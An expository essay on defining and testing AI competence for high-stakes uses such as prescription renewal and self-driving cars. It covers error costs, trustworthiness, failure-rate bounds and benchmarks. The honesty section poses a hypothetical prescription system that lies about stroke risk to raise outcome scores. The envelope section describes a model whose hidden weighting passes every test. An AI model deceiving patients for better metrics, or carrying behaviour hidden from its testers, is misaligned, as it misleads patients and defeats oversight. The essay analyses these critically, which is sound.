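# Defining and Measuring the Competence of AI Systems in High-Stakes Use

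## What it means for an AI system to be competent

An AI system is competent when it performs a stated task, under stated conditions, at or above a stated level of quality. The term comes from ordinary talk about people and their professions, which use examinations, licences and supervised practice to establish competence. A competent surgeon has shown that she can perform certain operations, and her competence doesn't extend to unrelated tasks such as flying a plane. The question became practical for AI when hospitals, courts and carmakers began to let software make decisions in which a mistake can injure someone or deprive them of their liberty. Regulators, buyers and judges then need a way to determine whether a given system is good enough for a given use, without relying on a general impression of its intelligence.

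People often disagree about whether an AI system is good enough because they disagree about what it is supposed to do, for whom, and compared with what. The British philosopher Onora O'Neill makes the same point about people in her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* She says the sensible reply to a pollster who asks whether you trust primary school teachers is "To do what?" She would trust one teacher she knows to teach the reception class to read, but never to drive the school minibus.

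### The five parts of the definition

An AI system might renew prescriptions for stable patients, as one does in a Utah pilot. When a patient who has taken the same blood-pressure tablets for three years asks for more, the system reads the patient's record and either renews the prescription or refers the patient to a doctor.

The system's only task here is to decide whether an existing prescription can continue unchanged. The operating conditions are the users, inputs, places and circumstances that the approval covers, for example adults on a steady dose with recent blood tests and a complete record, at a clinic where a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. The comparator is the standard against which the system is judged. For the clinic, this might be its present practice, in which doctors approve renewals from the record between appointments. Under British law,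 the comparator for self-driving vehicles is a careful and competent driver. Someone must also set the required level of performance and decide how serious each kind of error is. The system can renew a prescription that has become dangerous, or send a patient to an unnecessary appointment.

Two cases with invented numbers show how the parts work together. In the first, 200 of 10,000 requests from stable patients are unsafe to grant, because the patient's kidneys have worsened or another doctor has added a drug that interacts with the tablets. The system misses 5 per cent of the unsafe requests and needlessly refers 10 per cent of the safe ones. The reviewing physician catches 80 per cent of the system's wrong renewals. The clinic's doctors, working without the system, miss 2.5 per cent of unsafe requests. In the second case, sicker patients use the same software, so 2,000 of 10,000 requests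 are unsafe, but every error rate stays the same.

| Per 10,000 requests | Stable patients | Sicker patients |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests | 200 | 2,000 |
| Wrong renewals, system alone | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong renewals, system plus physician review | 2 | 20 |
| Wrong renewals, present practice | 5 | 50 |
| Needless appointments | 980 | 800 |
| Correct decisions, system alone | 90.1% | 91.0% |

Suppose the clinic requires no more wrong renewals than its doctors make now, which is 5. For stable patients, the system passes with physician review, making 2 wrong renewals, but the same software makes 10 without review and fails.

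Among sicker patients, the system with review still does better than the doctors, with 20 wrong renewals in 10,000 compared with their 50. If the clinic had instead written its standard as a ceiling of 5 wrong renewals in 10,000, that would have been equivalent to "as good as our doctors" for stable patients, but for sicker patients the system would meet the doctors' standard and fail the ceiling. No further fact about the system can settle which standard the clinic should have meant. The assumption of constant error rates is also generous to the system, because sicker patients have longer records and take more drugs, so the software would probably miss a larger share of the dangers.

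Overall accuracy is no help here. It goes up slightly, from 90.1 to 91.0 per cent, while the dangerous errors rise tenfold, because a sicker population contains fewer safe requests for the system to refer by mistake. This is why the cost of each kind of error needs its own place in the definition. Let q be the share of requests that are unsafe, m the share of those that the system misses, and r the share of safe requests that it needlessly refers. Let H be the harm of a wrong renewal and D the cost of a needless appointment. The expected cost of one request is then

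qmH + (1 − q)rD.

If appointments catch every danger, the clinic could avoid wrong renewals by giving every patient one, with an expected harm of (1 − q)D per request from wasted appointments. The unreviewed system is better than this only while H/D is below (1 − q)(1 − r)/(qm), which is 882 for stable patients and 72 for sicker patients. Somebody who thinks a wrong renewal is 500 times as bad as a wasted appointment should therefore prefer the unreviewed system for stable patients and universal appointments for sicker ones. The judgment also depends on the alternative, because the unreviewed system did worse on wrong renewals than the doctors' present practice but is better overall than universal appointments when H/D is below the threshold.

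Changing the system's task, by contrast, can leave its competence unknown. Suppose the clinic is pleased with how the system renews prescriptions and lets it write new ones. A new prescription requires a diagnosis, a choice among drugs and a starting dose, and the renewal results don't measure any of these. The system might do this well, but with no evidence either way, the case for approving it is about as weak as if it had failed.

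### What makes a use high-stakes

The stakes of a use depend on how severe the harm from an error can be, whether anyone can undo that harm, and whether a person can catch the error before it causes harm. In the formula, severity is the size of H. Wrongly renewing a hay-fever tablet may do nothing, while wrongly renewing a blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed. If the harm is irreversible, H stays large because no later correction can reduce it. A human check lowers m. In the example, the physician cut the share of dangers that got through from 5 per cent to 1.

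Cautious errors can also cause serious harm. Refusing to renew a prescription for blood-pressure tablets usually leads only to a phone call, but refusing to renew an epilepsy drug on a Friday evening may leave the patient without it for the weekend and lead to seizures. For that drug, D can approach H, and referring every doubtful case is no longer a safe policy.

A human check matters only to the extent that it catches errors. A physician who has ten seconds per case, or who can't see the blood tests, barely changes m. The label "high-stakes" therefore applies to a particular use, including its drugs, patients and staffing. It rarely fits a piece of software or a whole industry; hospitals, for example, also use AI to draft staff rotas.

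### Capability, reliability and honesty

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time, under favourable conditions, so one good demonstration establishes it. Competence requires much more evidence because it concerns how often the system succeeds, on which cases, and how serious its failures are. Karlapalem (2023), in *A Case for Competent AI Systems*, describes the contrast as "what it can do vs. what it does successfully" and illustrates it with a 1966 American lawsuit. James Liebman was returning to his motel room at night, looking at a business associate inside, when he walked through a closed glass door. On Karlapalem's reading, Liebman had the capability to avoid the door but lacked the competency. The court's opinion suggests a slightly different reading. The closed door was hard to detect with the lights on inside and darkness outside, and the judges would not hold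 that people in general should have known it was there. On this reading, Liebman walked as competently as anyone does, but ordinary walking had not prepared him for those conditions. Many AI failures probably have this form, which is a reason to state the conditions explicitly in the definition of competence.

Karlapalem also holds that the least competent component limits the whole system. This is a correct upper limit where every step has to succeed, but it overstates how reliable the system is. If a prescription renewal depends on four steps (reading the record, matching the drug, checking the tests, sending the order) and each succeeds 99 times in 100 independently of the rest, the whole renewal succeeds about 96 times in 100.

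Reliability is the extent to which performance holds across repeated runs and ordinary changes of conditions. O'Neill would not trust some of her competent, honest friends to post a letter, because they forget. An AI system is similarly unreliable if it answers a request correctly today and the same request incorrectly tomorrow. Average accuracy can hide this inconsistency. Two systems may each decide 95 requests in 100 correctly, but one fails the same five patients every time, while the other fails each patient one time in twenty. If a clinic can identify the five, it can exclude patients like them from the first system's operating conditions, but it has no such group to exclude for the second.

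An AI system is honest when it states what it represents as true, as judged by the best available test. An honest system can still be mistaken. O'Neill gives the example of friends who overestimate their own competence without lying. The corresponding fault in an AI system is poor calibration, a mismatch between its stated confidence and how often it is right.

In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) make competence the objective and honesty a constraint on how a system may pursue it. They keep the two separate because some lies produce good results. Patients who have inflated confidence in a treatment stick to it better. Suppose the prescription system tells patients that one missed tablet doubles their risk of a stroke, and the best available test indicates that the system represents this claim as false. More patients take their tablets, their blood pressure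 falls, and the system scores higher on a test of health outcomes. If honesty were only one term in the score, a large enough health benefit would outweigh any lie. A constraint rules out the lie whatever its benefit, but still lets the system choose, as an honest clinician does, what to emphasize, how to frame it, and in what order to break the news.

They argue from incentives and offer no experiment in which a system trained on outcomes learned to tell such lies. Their definition is also broad, covering strategic omission and distorted confidence as well as false statements, all assessed against the model's own probability distributions. Whether those distributions amount to anything like belief is disputed, and tests that separate dishonesty from error must address that question. They don't expect perfection from commercial products. In their view, an assistant may draft a persuasive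 sales pitch as long as it doesn't fabricate the testimonial. Even so, a measure of results alone can't distinguish a system that helps people by informing them from one that helps them by deceiving them.

### Competence as one part of trustworthiness

In her half of O'Neill and Bardrick's *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (2017), a briefing note for the British Academy, O'Neill names three standards of trustworthiness: honesty in claims and commitments, competence at the relevant tasks, and reliability in both. Reliability here means being consistently honest and competent, so it cannot be assessed apart from the other two. O'Neill considers all three indispensable but does not claim that they are the only standards that matter.

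In her view, people need to trust the trustworthy and mistrust the rest. She developed the account in response to a habit of treating trust as good in itself and wanting society to have more of it. The investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernie Madoff, she argues, trusted too much. Opinion polls are little help in deciding whom to trust, because they record attitudes to whole classes of people, with questions such as "Do you trust fishmongers?" A poll that asks "Do you trust AI?" has the same problem.

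In an earlier lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she observes that trustworthiness is hard to judge partly because untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness. Elsewhere she jokes that she has not spotted any friends who are competent and reliable but extremely dishonest. This combination is also hard to detect in AI, because a dishonest system that performs well gives people no reason to investigate it.

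The lecture on audit lists honesty, reliability, competence and motivation. The 2017 note omits motivation, which makes the account much easier to apply to software. But O'Neill was writing about people and institutions, and some philosophers think motivation is central to trustworthiness. Karen Jones holds that a person is trustworthy towards you in some domain if she is competent in it and would treat your counting on her as a compelling reason to act as you expect. A prescription system presumably takes nothing as a reason, so perhaps it can be dependable but not trustworthy.

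In *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, Purves and Davis face the same difficulty with police forces and courts. Their solution is to consider an institution's design instead of its motive. An institution is responsive to the people who count on it if its rules, supervision and incentives are meant to make its staff act as those people count on them to act, and do so to a satisfactory degree. Their example is the Rampart scandal in Los Angeles, which implicated as many as 70 police officers in crimes that included stealing cocaine from evidence lockers. The department's own inquiry found its supervision inadequate. Purves and Davis argue that inadequate supervision would have made the department less competent even if no officer had stolen anything. By the same reasoning, a clinic that has no way to notice an AI system's wrong renewals has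 a defect even before the first one occurs.

In 2024, Purves, Sturm and Madock extended the account to AI in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence (Extended Abstract)*. They hold that a trustworthy system is competent at its assigned task and responsive to the morally salient facts of its setting, and that there is public evidence of both. They treat the AI as a distributed system inside an institution, so the system being judged plausibly includes the reviewing physician and the clinic's complaints procedure. Responsiveness would depend, for instance, on whether the arrangement takes account of a patient who cannot get an appointment for six weeks.

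They agree with O'Neill about competence and almost entirely about evidence. She thinks transparency is not enough, because people with little time or knowledge may be unable to find, follow or assess what is published. She is also wary of elaborate accountability, and quotes a midwife whose paperwork took longer than delivering the baby. She prefers the kind of evidence a shop gives when it takes back her socks without asking questions. The shop shows confidence in what it says by exposing itself to loss. A developer that pays for its system's mistakes would be giving similar evidence.

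The two accounts differ in their middle term, which is responsiveness in the institutional account and honesty in O'Neill's. Responsiveness rules out some failures that honesty allows, such as a truthful system's indifference to the patient in front of it. But the institutional account covers fewer systems. To exclude mere tools, Purves and colleagues confine it to "qualification problems", decisions about whether an individual qualifies for some beneficial or harmful treatment. Renewing a prescription plausibly counts, but braking for a cyclist does not, and it seems odd to exclude a car that carries people through traffic from the discussion of trustworthiness altogether. O'Neill's three standards readily apply to the car, at least where it or its maker makes claims. Neither account fixes a required level, and a theory of trustworthiness probably shouldn't, since the level depends on the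 stakes.

### Testing tasks or testing abilities

Hernández-Orallo argues in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter for the OECD, that success at one task is a poor guide to what else a system can do. He therefore rejects the assumption, made so far in this discussion, that the thing to test is a task. Computers surpassed the best humans at chess in the late 1990s, but matching them at Go took about another twenty years and a completely different method. When he wrote, robots had been cleaning floors in homes for years, but none could properly clear a table full of objects. Developers can also fit a system to the particular tasks in a test. His chapter predates today's general-purpose chatbots, which arguably strengthen his case because people use them for tasks that no tester listed.

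Hernández-Orallo would test abilities, the underlying capacities from which skills and task performance develop. He and Vold listed 14, including memory, planning, navigation, quantitative and logical reasoning, modelling other minds, and metacognition, which includes estimating one's own chance of success. They list two abilities separately if a system could conceivably master one and fail at the other. Lists drawn up for humans need to be adapted, because abilities that occur together in people may not occur together in machines.

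If the clinic wants to know whether a prescription system that renews prescriptions well might also prescribe well, a profile of the system's abilities looks more informative than results from another thousand renewals. Metacognition matters even for renewals, since the system has to identify which cases to refer.

An ability profile doesn't yield the number in the table. Converting a reasoning score into wrong renewals per 10,000 would require a theory connecting the two, and that theory would need testing on prescriptions. Hernández-Orallo grants that a test isolating a single ability is hard to build, and proposes linking many abilities to many tests. The chess example also supports testing a system on the task it will be used for, which is the prudent course if skill at one game tells you so little about skill at the next.

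His remark about lorry drivers suggests what task tests and lists of abilities should each do. Employers who test people on a specific task usually check some other skills too and take many more for granted, such as understanding an order from the boss. A driving examiner doesn't check whether the candidate can tell a child from a bollard, because human candidates can, but someone has to check whether a machine can. Approval for a high-stakes use should therefore still depend on the task test, but that test must cover much that a test for people leaves out, and a list of abilities is a sensible place to look for the omissions.

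### The competence envelope

The operating conditions in the prescription example were a list: stable patients, full records, a physician at hand. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, a preprint, turn the list into a space. They measure four kinds of stress on a system in use. Drift means that the cases differ from those in testing. Scarcity means that there are few examples of the kind at hand. Contamination covers tampered or abnormal inputs, and resource degradation covers failing hardware, memory or power. Each moment of use is a point ω with four coordinates, and the competence envelope is the region where two guarantees hold together:

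K(α, β) = {ω : C(ω) ≥ 1 − α and F(ω) ≥ 1 − β}.

C is the dependability of the predictions, for example how often a range of candidate answers contains the right one. F is the fidelity of the explanation, or how closely the stated reasons match what the model computes. The tolerances α and β set how much shortfall is acceptable. If both guarantees weaken steadily as stress grows, the boundary in any direction is the point where the first one fails. An ordinary system gives no sign that it has crossed this boundary. It keeps answering with the same confidence and with reasons that look just as good. Shakhovska and colleagues regard this lack of warning as the worst danger.

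They require the second guarantee because of a theorem that can be proved with the clinic example. Suppose the patient record has a field that is blank for everyone in the test. One model ignores the field, and a second is identical except that it gives the field a heavy weight. The two models produce the same output for every patient in the test, so their accuracy, calibration and every other statistic of those outputs are the same. If the second model is then installed in a hospital that fills in the field, some of its decisions will change. No test of these predictions could have told the models apart, but an inspector with access to the weights could have.

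Shakhovska and colleagues offer this as proof that such a pair can exist, and do not claim that deployed models typically contain such a weight. They also do not rule out monitors that watch live inputs after deployment. On a dataset of climate discourse, their own monitor anticipated errors up to six years ahead with a rank correlation of 0.90, and letting the system abstain based on the monitor's signal cut errors by 28 per cent. This is encouraging, but climate discourse is very different from pharmacy work.

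The theorem is at least as strong an argument for stating operating conditions carefully as it is for inspecting explanations. The two models differ only on inputs that the test left out, so testing with the field filled in would reveal the difference through predictions alone. Nobody can foresee every blank field, and looking inside the model would help with the ones testers miss, provided that the inspector has a trusted reference profile from which F can measure distance. Outsiders who can reach a commercial model only through its vendor's interface can't look inside it, so Shakhovska and colleagues suggest audits on the vendor's side or agreements with third-party evaluators.

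The envelope is also stricter than competence as defined above, because it requires good explanations. A system that renews prescriptions correctly but explains its decisions badly is competent, yet falls outside its envelope. The added requirement makes most sense where a person relies on the explanation. A physician with a minute per case will read the stated reason before the record, and a plausible reason could lead her to approve a wrong renewal, even though her review was what made the system acceptable.

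## How much testing it takes to show that failures are rare

In the prescription example, one of the clinic's possible standards was at most 5 wrong renewals in 10,000 requests. Testing a system against a standard like this means running it on a sample of cases and counting the failures. A few dozen cases will usually expose a system that fails often. Showing that failures are rare takes far more cases, and for the rarest and worst failures it can take more testing than anyone could finish before release.

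### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, where a trial is one case whose outcome somebody then judges right or wrong. The chance that a single trial is clean is 1 − p. If the trials are independent, the chance that n of them in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n clean trials wants to know how large p could be without making that record a surprise. By the usual convention a surprise is something with less than a 5 per cent chance, so the largest p still in play solves

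(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and when p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. The upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

After 250 trials without a failure, about the number of patients in one phase of the Utah pilot, the bound is 3/250, or 1.2 per cent. A system that got 1.2 per cent of its cases wrong would still get 250 in a row right about one time in twenty. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and ruling out the clinic's ceiling of 5 in 10,000 takes about 6,000.

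In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality for their keyhole operations. They collected published series of appendix and gall-bladder operations, none of which had recorded a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The highest rate of such injuries compatible with the data ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series. One series was published with the claim that keyhole surgery was the method of choice for removing an appendix, which Eypasch and colleagues thought premature or even irresponsible based on a single study.

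The bound is easy to misuse as an estimate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, regulatory guidance applies the rule to side effects that appeared only after a drug went on sale, which can make them look more common than they are. An effect seen in none of 3,000 trial patients is given a rate of 1 in 1,000, while simple division gives an effect seen in one patient a rate of 1 in 3,000. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also criticises the rule because adding separate bounds can give too high a total. A tester who lists ten kinds of wrong renewal and sees none of them in 3,000 trials could bound each kind at 0.1 per cent and arrive at a total of 1 per cent, although the same trials already put all ten kinds together below 0.1 per cent.

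### When failures do occur

Most systems will fail at least once in 3,000 trials. After one failure, the bound is the value of p at which one failure or none would have a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

The 3 in the rule of three then becomes about 4.7, and after two failures about 6.3.

| Failures seen | Bound after 250 trials | Trials needed to rule out 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
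| 0 | 1.2% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 4,750 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 6,300 |

Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) extend the rule to cases with some failures. They also apply the original rule to future patients, concluding that an event that happened to none of n patients could quite possibly happen to three of the next n.

Each row of the table is correct for a developer who fixed that number of trials beforehand. It would be a misuse of the table to plan 3,000 trials, extend the test to 4,750 after one failure, and extend it again to 6,300 after a second. A system whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 would then have three chances to pass. Its chance of having passed would be about 5 per cent at 3,000 trials, 7.6 per cent by 4,750 and 9 per cent by 6,300.

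*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses this problem for chatbots and agents, which can fail in more ways than anybody can list in advance. It bounds the chance that the next output contains a new kind of failure, substantively different from all those seen so far. The bound has to hold even if the developer keeps checking it and uses it to decide when to stop testing. The bound is useful before release, but familiar failures may still be frequent even when the chance of a new kind is low.

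The definition of a failure matters as much as the number of trials. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures in use by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries, so a 1.2 per cent rate means 12,000 failures in a million requests. It repeats the calculation under three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful outputs, the next adds failures to refuse, and the broadest adds gibberish. The choice of definition partly determines which model looks better, because the model GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10 per cent of the time, while Gemma produced essentially none but failed to refuse in 14.14 per cent of cases.

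### Miles on the road

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

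Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote their paper. Its successor, Waymo, has since driven more than a hundred million miles without a human driver, but mostly by carrying the public, so it decided to release the system before it had this evidence.

Showing that a self-driving car is safer than human drivers takes even longer. If its true death rate were 20 per cent below the human rate, a test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles, which the same hundred cars would cover in about 500 years. Detecting a 5 per cent improvement would take 215 billion miles, while detecting a death rate half the human one would take between one and two billion. Just estimating the car's death rate to within 20 per cent, if it is close to the human rate, takes 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires about 96 deaths.

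The death rate for human drivers also changes. It was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, and much of the fall since then came from better vehicle design. If a company spent decades proving that its cars were as safe as the human drivers of 2013, that benchmark would be out of date by the time it finished.

### The argument from aviation

Engineers had met the same difficulty with aircraft. In their 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli started from the usual requirement for life-critical systems, that the probability of failure be between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. At 10⁻⁹ for ten hours, one copy of the software would run for 1.1 million years on average before it failed. Even with ten thousand copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

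They then considered whether engineers could shorten the testing by repairing each bug as it appears, plotting the falling failure rate and extrapolating. In one program from an earlier experiment, the rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend held, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the twenty-third bug would take about 340,000 years.

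Redundancy looks more promising, but its benefit depends on whether the redundant programs fail independently. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system takes the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Testing cannot settle whether very reliable versions fail independently, since versions that fail together once in 10⁷ hours would probably get through a century of tests without doing so. A clinic that has one AI model check another faces the same difficulty, because models trained on much the same text may well make mistakes on the same patients.

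Littlewood and Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, reached the same limit in 1993 by a Bayesian argument. Start with no opinion about the failure rate, treating every value as equally plausible, and watch the system run for T hours without failing. The probability that it survives another t hours is then

T/(T + t).

A year without a failure therefore gives even odds that the next year will also pass without one. To be 99 per cent sure of the next year, we first need 99 years without a failure. To be sure of a ten-hour flight with probability 1 − 10⁻⁹, we need about 10¹⁰ hours without a failure, the same million-odd years as before.

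Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly, which covers many uses of AI. A flight-control computer takes ten or more inputs a second, so it has at least 360,000 chances to fail in ten hours of flight. A system that handles one input a day has very few, and if each test takes a tenth of a second, a tester could reach aviation-grade figures in about 16 months. Requests for prescription renewals also arrive slowly. Software can replay years of them in an afternoon, but someone still has to judge the answers. At five minutes a record, a doctor would need 250 hours to judge 3,000 trials, which is expensive but possible. So despite the aviation argument, a clinic can still test for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, though not for one in a billion.

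### Errors over many steps

An assistant that books tests, reads the results and writes to the patient may take dozens of steps, and a mistake at any of them can spoil the task. If each step succeeds with probability s, independently of the rest, all n succeed with probability sⁿ. At 99 per cent per step, the four-step renewal succeeds about 96 times in 100, and a 50-step task succeeds about 61 times in 100.

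The figure depends heavily on whether errors are independent. If no task ever contained more than one error, only half of all tasks would succeed. If errors always fell together, so that 1 task in 100 went wrong at every step, 99 per cent would succeed. A check that catches and repairs nine errors in ten lowers the error rate per step to 0.1 per cent and raises success over 50 steps to about 95 per cent.

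To succeed on 99 per cent of 50-step tasks, a system with independent errors must make no more than about one error per 5,000 steps. By the rule of three, showing that error rate takes 15,000 steps without an error. Testing whole tasks takes 300 tasks without a failure, which is also 15,000 steps, so counting steps doesn't reduce the amount of testing. Whole tasks are the better test because the result holds whether or not errors within a task are independent.

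### How costs set the acceptable rate

Whether 1.2 per cent is good enough depends on what the errors cost. Let H again be the harm of a wrong renewal and D the cost of a needless appointment, and assume that an appointment would catch any danger. If a share e of the renewals that the system grants are wrong, letting it grant them beats giving those patients appointments as long as eH < (1 − e)D, or

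e < D/(D + H).

The rule of three turns each such limit into an amount of testing.

| Harm of a wrong renewal, in needless appointments (H/D) | Highest acceptable share of wrong renewals | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 150 |
| 500 | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| 5,000 | 0.02% | 15,000 |

A record of 250 renewals without an error would be enough for hay-fever tablets if a wrong renewal is only 50 times as bad as a wasted appointment, but far from enough for a blood thinner. The same ratio also determines when to refer an individual patient. If an unsafe renewal is 500 times as bad as a wasted appointment, the system should refer anyone whose renewal has more than a 1 in 501 chance of being unsafe, even though nearly all of those patients would have been fine.

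Choosing a confidence level is also a judgment about the harm that errors would cause. At 99 per cent confidence, Kalra and Paddock's requirement of 275 million miles rises to about 420 million. At 50 per cent, a level that carmakers sometimes use for components, it falls to 64 million. A lax test lets dangerous cars onto the road, but a strict one can keep out cars that would have saved lives, which Kalra and Paddock also count as a serious error. Britain has declined to set a numerical target for self-driving vehicles, but its regulators will still have to weigh these two risks whenever they approve or refuse one.

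### What the arithmetic assumes

All these figures assume that the trials are independent, the test cases resemble those the system will meet in use, and the system doesn't change. AI systems often break all three assumptions.

The study of GPT-OSS and Gemma drew 9,000 outputs from each model, but used only 90 prompts. If outputs from the same prompt tend to all succeed or all fail, the evidence is closer to 90 independent trials than to 9,000. If no failures were observed, the upper bound on the failure rate would then be about 3 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent.

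Testing on unrepresentative cases can be more misleading. Suppose the prescription system fails whenever a patient takes a certain pair of drugs, and 1 patient in 500 at the test clinic takes them. The chance that 250 test patients include no one taking the pair is about 60 per cent, so the system will probably pass. At a hospital where 1 patient in 20 takes the pair, it will fail 5 per cent of the time. Looking at subgroups separately helps, but each subgroup has fewer cases. If 25 of the 250 patients were over 80 and the system made no errors with them, its failure rate for that age group could still be as high as about 11 per cent.

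Strictly, testing must start over with every new version of a system, so a vendor that tested each monthly release on 250 cases would never get a bound below 1.2 per cent for any of them. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, treats evaluation as part of every retraining for as long as a model is in service. Systems that learn continuously are even harder to test because they keep changing. Discarding all earlier evidence after a small repair seems too severe, but failure-free trials from before the repair count only to the extent that someone can show the repair did not change the rest of the system.

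Strigini has made the same point about cars. In a defence of the RAND argument quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion (Jones, 2025), he says the argument assumes that the system and the way it is used do not change. He adds that it also assumes accident-free driving is the only available evidence of safety.

### Evidence beyond the count of clean trials

Developers usually have other evidence, which they can present in a safety case, a written argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use, with support for each step. For a car, that support might include brake tests, proofs about parts of the code, and an analysis of what happens when a sensor fails. A safety case can use knowledge of why a system works, which a count of trials without failures leaves out. Its weakness is that someone has to judge how strong each piece of evidence is. Butler and Finelli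 point out that no experiment can show which way of writing software gives the reliability aviation requires, because the comparison would need the same impossible test.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replies that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He argues that where it is possible, a developer who merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce the risk. That seems right, so developers shouldn't use a safety case as an excuse to skip a feasible test.

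Bayesian methods can include earlier evidence in the calculation. Suppose a clinic judges that experience with a similar system is equivalent to 1,000 clean trials. After 250 clean trials of the new system, the 95 per cent bound falls from 1.2 per cent to 3/1,250, or 0.24 per cent. Four-fifths of the evidence behind that bound comes from the older system, and if its record deserved only half the weight, the bound would be 0.4 per cent. The choice of prior matters even when the clinic claims no earlier knowledge. Two standard ways of expressing ignorance, the uniform and Jeffreys priors, give expected failure rates of 0.4 and 0.2 per cent after the same 250 clean trials. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues on these grounds for being "candid" instead of "conservative". A deliberately pessimistic figure can lead to a worse decision, for instance if a clinic rejects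 a system that is better than its doctors. The advice is sound for an analyst with no stake in the answer, but when the vendor supplies the prior, a regulator has good reason to ask what the bound would be without it.

Simulation makes it cheap for a company to test software over 275 million miles, including in situations too dangerous or too rare to test on a road. But the rule of three then bounds the failure rate only in the simulator. A hazard that nobody thought to program never occurs there, however many miles the software drives, and the National Academies study warns that such gaps can be very hard to find.

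Near misses and minor failures are common enough to count. American drivers have 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so Kalra and Paddock's failure-free test needs only 3.9 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million for crashes. Using crash rates as a proxy for death rates assumes that the two are related in the same way for self-driving cars as for human drivers. A self-driving car might avoid nearly every minor collision in a car park but, on rare occasions, fail to detect a pedestrian at night. An early comparison of Google's cars with human drivers suggested that the cars had fewer crashes that only damaged property, but they hadn't driven far enough to support conclusions about injuries or deaths. Many crashes by human drivers also go unreported, and the true rate may be about 382 per 100 million miles. A company that records every minor crash will therefore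 look worse than it is when compared with the official figure of 190.

In a staged release, some of the testing happens in real use, with measures to limit the harm. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share the liability, along with rules that regulators review and revise on a schedule. A clinic might start with 250 requests and then allow 3,000 more. If the true failure rate were as high as the first stage leaves possible, the second would produce about 36 wrong renewals. The reviewing physician, catching 80 per cent of them, would miss about 7. Patients in the early stages bear that risk for the benefit of later patients, and they ought to know it. Harms that take years to appear, such as slow kidney damage, can also go unnoticed until long after the clinic has moved to the next stage. If the vendor replaces the model between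 stages, the count has to start again, with more patients already depending on the software.

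## Benchmark and examination scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Buyers usually see a system's benchmark score long before anyone has counted its failures in use. The vendor of the prescription system, for example, might report that its model answers 95 per cent of medical examination questions correctly. The clinic wants to know how many wrong renewals to expect in 10,000 requests, and estimating that from the examination score requires several assumptions.

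### From a score to a job

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for a phenomenon, the ability its designers want to measure. Its example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the key. The designers then make a claim, for instance that a model with a high score reasons well about mathematics.

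To conclude from a score that a system is fit for a job, we have to assume that the answer key is right, that the model did not see the answers in training, and that the questions fairly sample the ability. We also have to assume that the ability carries over to the job, where records are messier and nobody has picked out the relevant facts. Lastly, we have to assume that the system will work as well with a clinic's software and patients as it did in the test. That assumption failed in an Oxford trial, where members of the public who consulted chatbots did much worse than the same chatbots did alone.

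### Licensing examinations

The best-known medical benchmark, MedQA, takes its multiple-choice questions from medical licensing examinations. *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2022) reported that GPT-3.5 scored 60.2 per cent on the American questions, enough to pass. Google's Med-PaLM 2 later scored 86.5 per cent, according to *OpenMedEval*, and its Med-Gemini scored 91.2 per cent, according to *Med42-v2* (2024). Models have since saturated tests of this kind, scoring so close to the top that the tests can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one.

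New doctors can pass their examination with a score of about 60 per cent, but they have also spent years on wards and will spend more under supervision. Without those other checks, that pass mark would be alarming. A model that passes the same examination has shown only the abilities that the examination tests.

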